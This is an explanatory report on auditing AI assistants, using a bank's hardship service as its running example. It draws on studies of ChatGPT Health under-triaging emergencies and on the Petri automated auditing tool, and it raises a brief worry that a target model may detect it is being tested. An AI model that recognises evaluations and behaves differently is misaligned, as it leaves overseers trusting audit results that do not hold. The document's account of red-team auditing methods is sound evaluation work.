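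ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It gave advice that was too urgent in 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well on cases in between and recognised classic emergencies such as strokes. An average over all 960 responses would have hidden this pattern.

The researchers varied one case in many ways, so they could also see what changed the advice. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that when the symptoms in a case were played down, the odds of less urgent advice rose by a factor of 11.7. That increase in odds would raise a 10% chance to about 57%. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) notes that suicide prevention messages sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases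 and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. A company that checked only whether the safeguard existed would have missed this.

The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, so a different set of cases might give a figure quite different from 52%. The cases also presented the medical facts in an orderly way, which patients may not do. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a separate study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but much less accurate advice when real people supplied the information. These people left out details or misread the model's first answer.

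The bank can use this design for its own audit. It could write 20 hardship cases and present each in four versions. In the first, the problem is stated plainly. In the second, the customer makes light of it, in the third, a partner does, and in the fourth, the unpaid rent comes up only at the end. If the assistant offers help in 19 of the plain versions but only nine of those in which the customer makes light of the problem, the auditors know that its response to such customers needs repair.

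Tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers also suggest that hints of distress deserve special attention. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, finds that newer versions respond much better to direct statements such as "I want to end it". It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which posed as a 13-year-old who self-harmed and got harmful content 44% of the time. Few of the bank's customers will write that they are in financial hardship. A customer might instead ask whether the bank can move a rent payment to the 28th, and the assistant could answer correctly without noticing why they asked.

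### Human test customers and automated auditors

Forty conversations with test customers take about 13 hours at 20 minutes each. Software can hold thousands overnight. The best-known tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and which needs only minutes of hands-on work to test an idea. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which works like this:

1. A person writes a short instruction, called a *seed*, such as "play a customer who hides how far behind on rent they are". Petri comes with over 170 seeds.
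2. A language model, the *auditor*, turns the seed into a realistic situation and talks to the system under test, the *target*. It also makes up the results of the target's tool calls.
3. The auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model scores the transcript against a fixed set of criteria.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* used Petri to test nine models with simulated users who had mental health problems. Each simulated user had a clinical profile and was instructed to draw out a concerning response in a conversation of up to ten turns. The test can therefore reveal failures that a determined user can produce, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet them. The researchers accessed the models through OpenRouter instead of the consumer apps, so they didn't test the apps' own safeguards.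 Claude Sonnet 4.5 played most of the users and was also one of the nine targets, so it may have missed weaknesses that it shares.

| | Human test customers | Automated auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Dozens of conversations, which can continue by phone or post | Thousands of conversations, with several attempts from the same starting point |
| Realism | Natural typing, impatience and misunderstanding, in the live app with real staff | Often too fluent, with invented tool results and no real queue behind them |
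| False findings | Few, mostly misunderstandings that a screen recording can settle | Potentially many, from judge errors and from tool results that the bank's systems would never return |

Checking false findings can take more time than the automation saves. Suppose an automated auditor holds 2,000 conversations and the assistant fails in 1% of them. If the auditor had the same error rates as the bank's own judge, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, it would flag 16 real failures and 99 false ones, and staff would have to read all 115.

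The target may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added features to make this less likely, along with 70 new scenarios, but neither can reproduce the real bank's operating conditions, such as a hardship team that is closed on Sundays. The bank should use automated auditors to search for weaknesses and have people confirm the serious ones in the live app. For example, if the software finds that the assistant ignores hardship when a customer jokes about it, five test customers can try the same joke in the app that afternoon.

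### Who should carry out the audit

One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. A product team that audits itself has a reason to find few problems, but outsiders usually have access to less information. Ramaswamy and colleagues could examine ChatGPT Health's advice but not its records of real patients, and no outside researcher could have compared the bank's announced plans with its lending system.

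The bank can get much of both by using internal auditors who report to the board's risk committee and whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product. The debt adviser on the panel provides an outside view, and an external firm could repeat part of the audit every second year. If that firm finds serious faults that the internal auditors missed, the bank has reason to change its internal audit as well as the assistant's prompt.

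Outsiders also have interests. Innovating for the Public Good included questions based on political attacks against Democratic candidates. Publishing the questions and the pass conditions lets others check whether such choices affected the result. Testing tools raise the same concern. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 Anthropic transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, so a company that sells models no longer runs the project that tests them.

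### When to audit

Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question, so the bank has to set its own schedule. It could audit the hardship journey in full twice a year and run smaller audits whenever something relevant changes.

The bank should time its full audits to finish before demand peaks. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations in its Claude app concerned elections or voting during one week before the midterms. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was over 5% on Election Day. People also wanted help deciding how to vote much more often in judicial races and ballot measures than in prominent contests. An auditor who tested only well-known races would have missed those requests. The bank can expect more customers in hardship in January, when Christmas bills arrive, so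 an audit that ends in October leaves time for repairs.

Auditors should also look where rules have changed. ISD, a research organisation, tested chatbots' answers on voting in ten US states, collecting 400 responses from each model. It chose the states partly because they had recently changed their election rules or faced lawsuits that might change them. At the bank, auditors should run a small audit after any change to the hardship policy, model, approval tool or staff rota, and after any severe complaint. If only the approval tool has changed, they can repeat the ten test cases that end in a plan, which takes a day or two. They need permission for this in advance, because one participant told Rao and colleagues that organisations can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from the rules on human subjects.

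Periodic audits are still slow for an assistant that may change every week. The audit of ChatGPT Health, which Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls its first independent safety evaluation, appeared within two months of the product's launch, but millions of people had already used the product by then. The failure rate an audit measures also goes out of date when the bank replaces the model. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring in their field. Innovating for the Public Good planned further rounds of questions up to and after Election Day.

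The objection is weaker for faults that lie outside the model. Replacing the model every week would not have changed the 12-hour limit or the hardship team's hours, and the Sunday fault would have remained after every update. Once auditors have found such a fault, engineers can often write an automatic check for it. The auditors took several days to compare announced plans with the lending system, but software can repeat the comparison every night. If a similar fault appeared at a random point between half-yearly audits, it would run for 13 weeks on average before the next audit began and affect about 260 customers. With the nightly comparison, staff would know about the fault by the first Monday, when it had affected about 20 customers.
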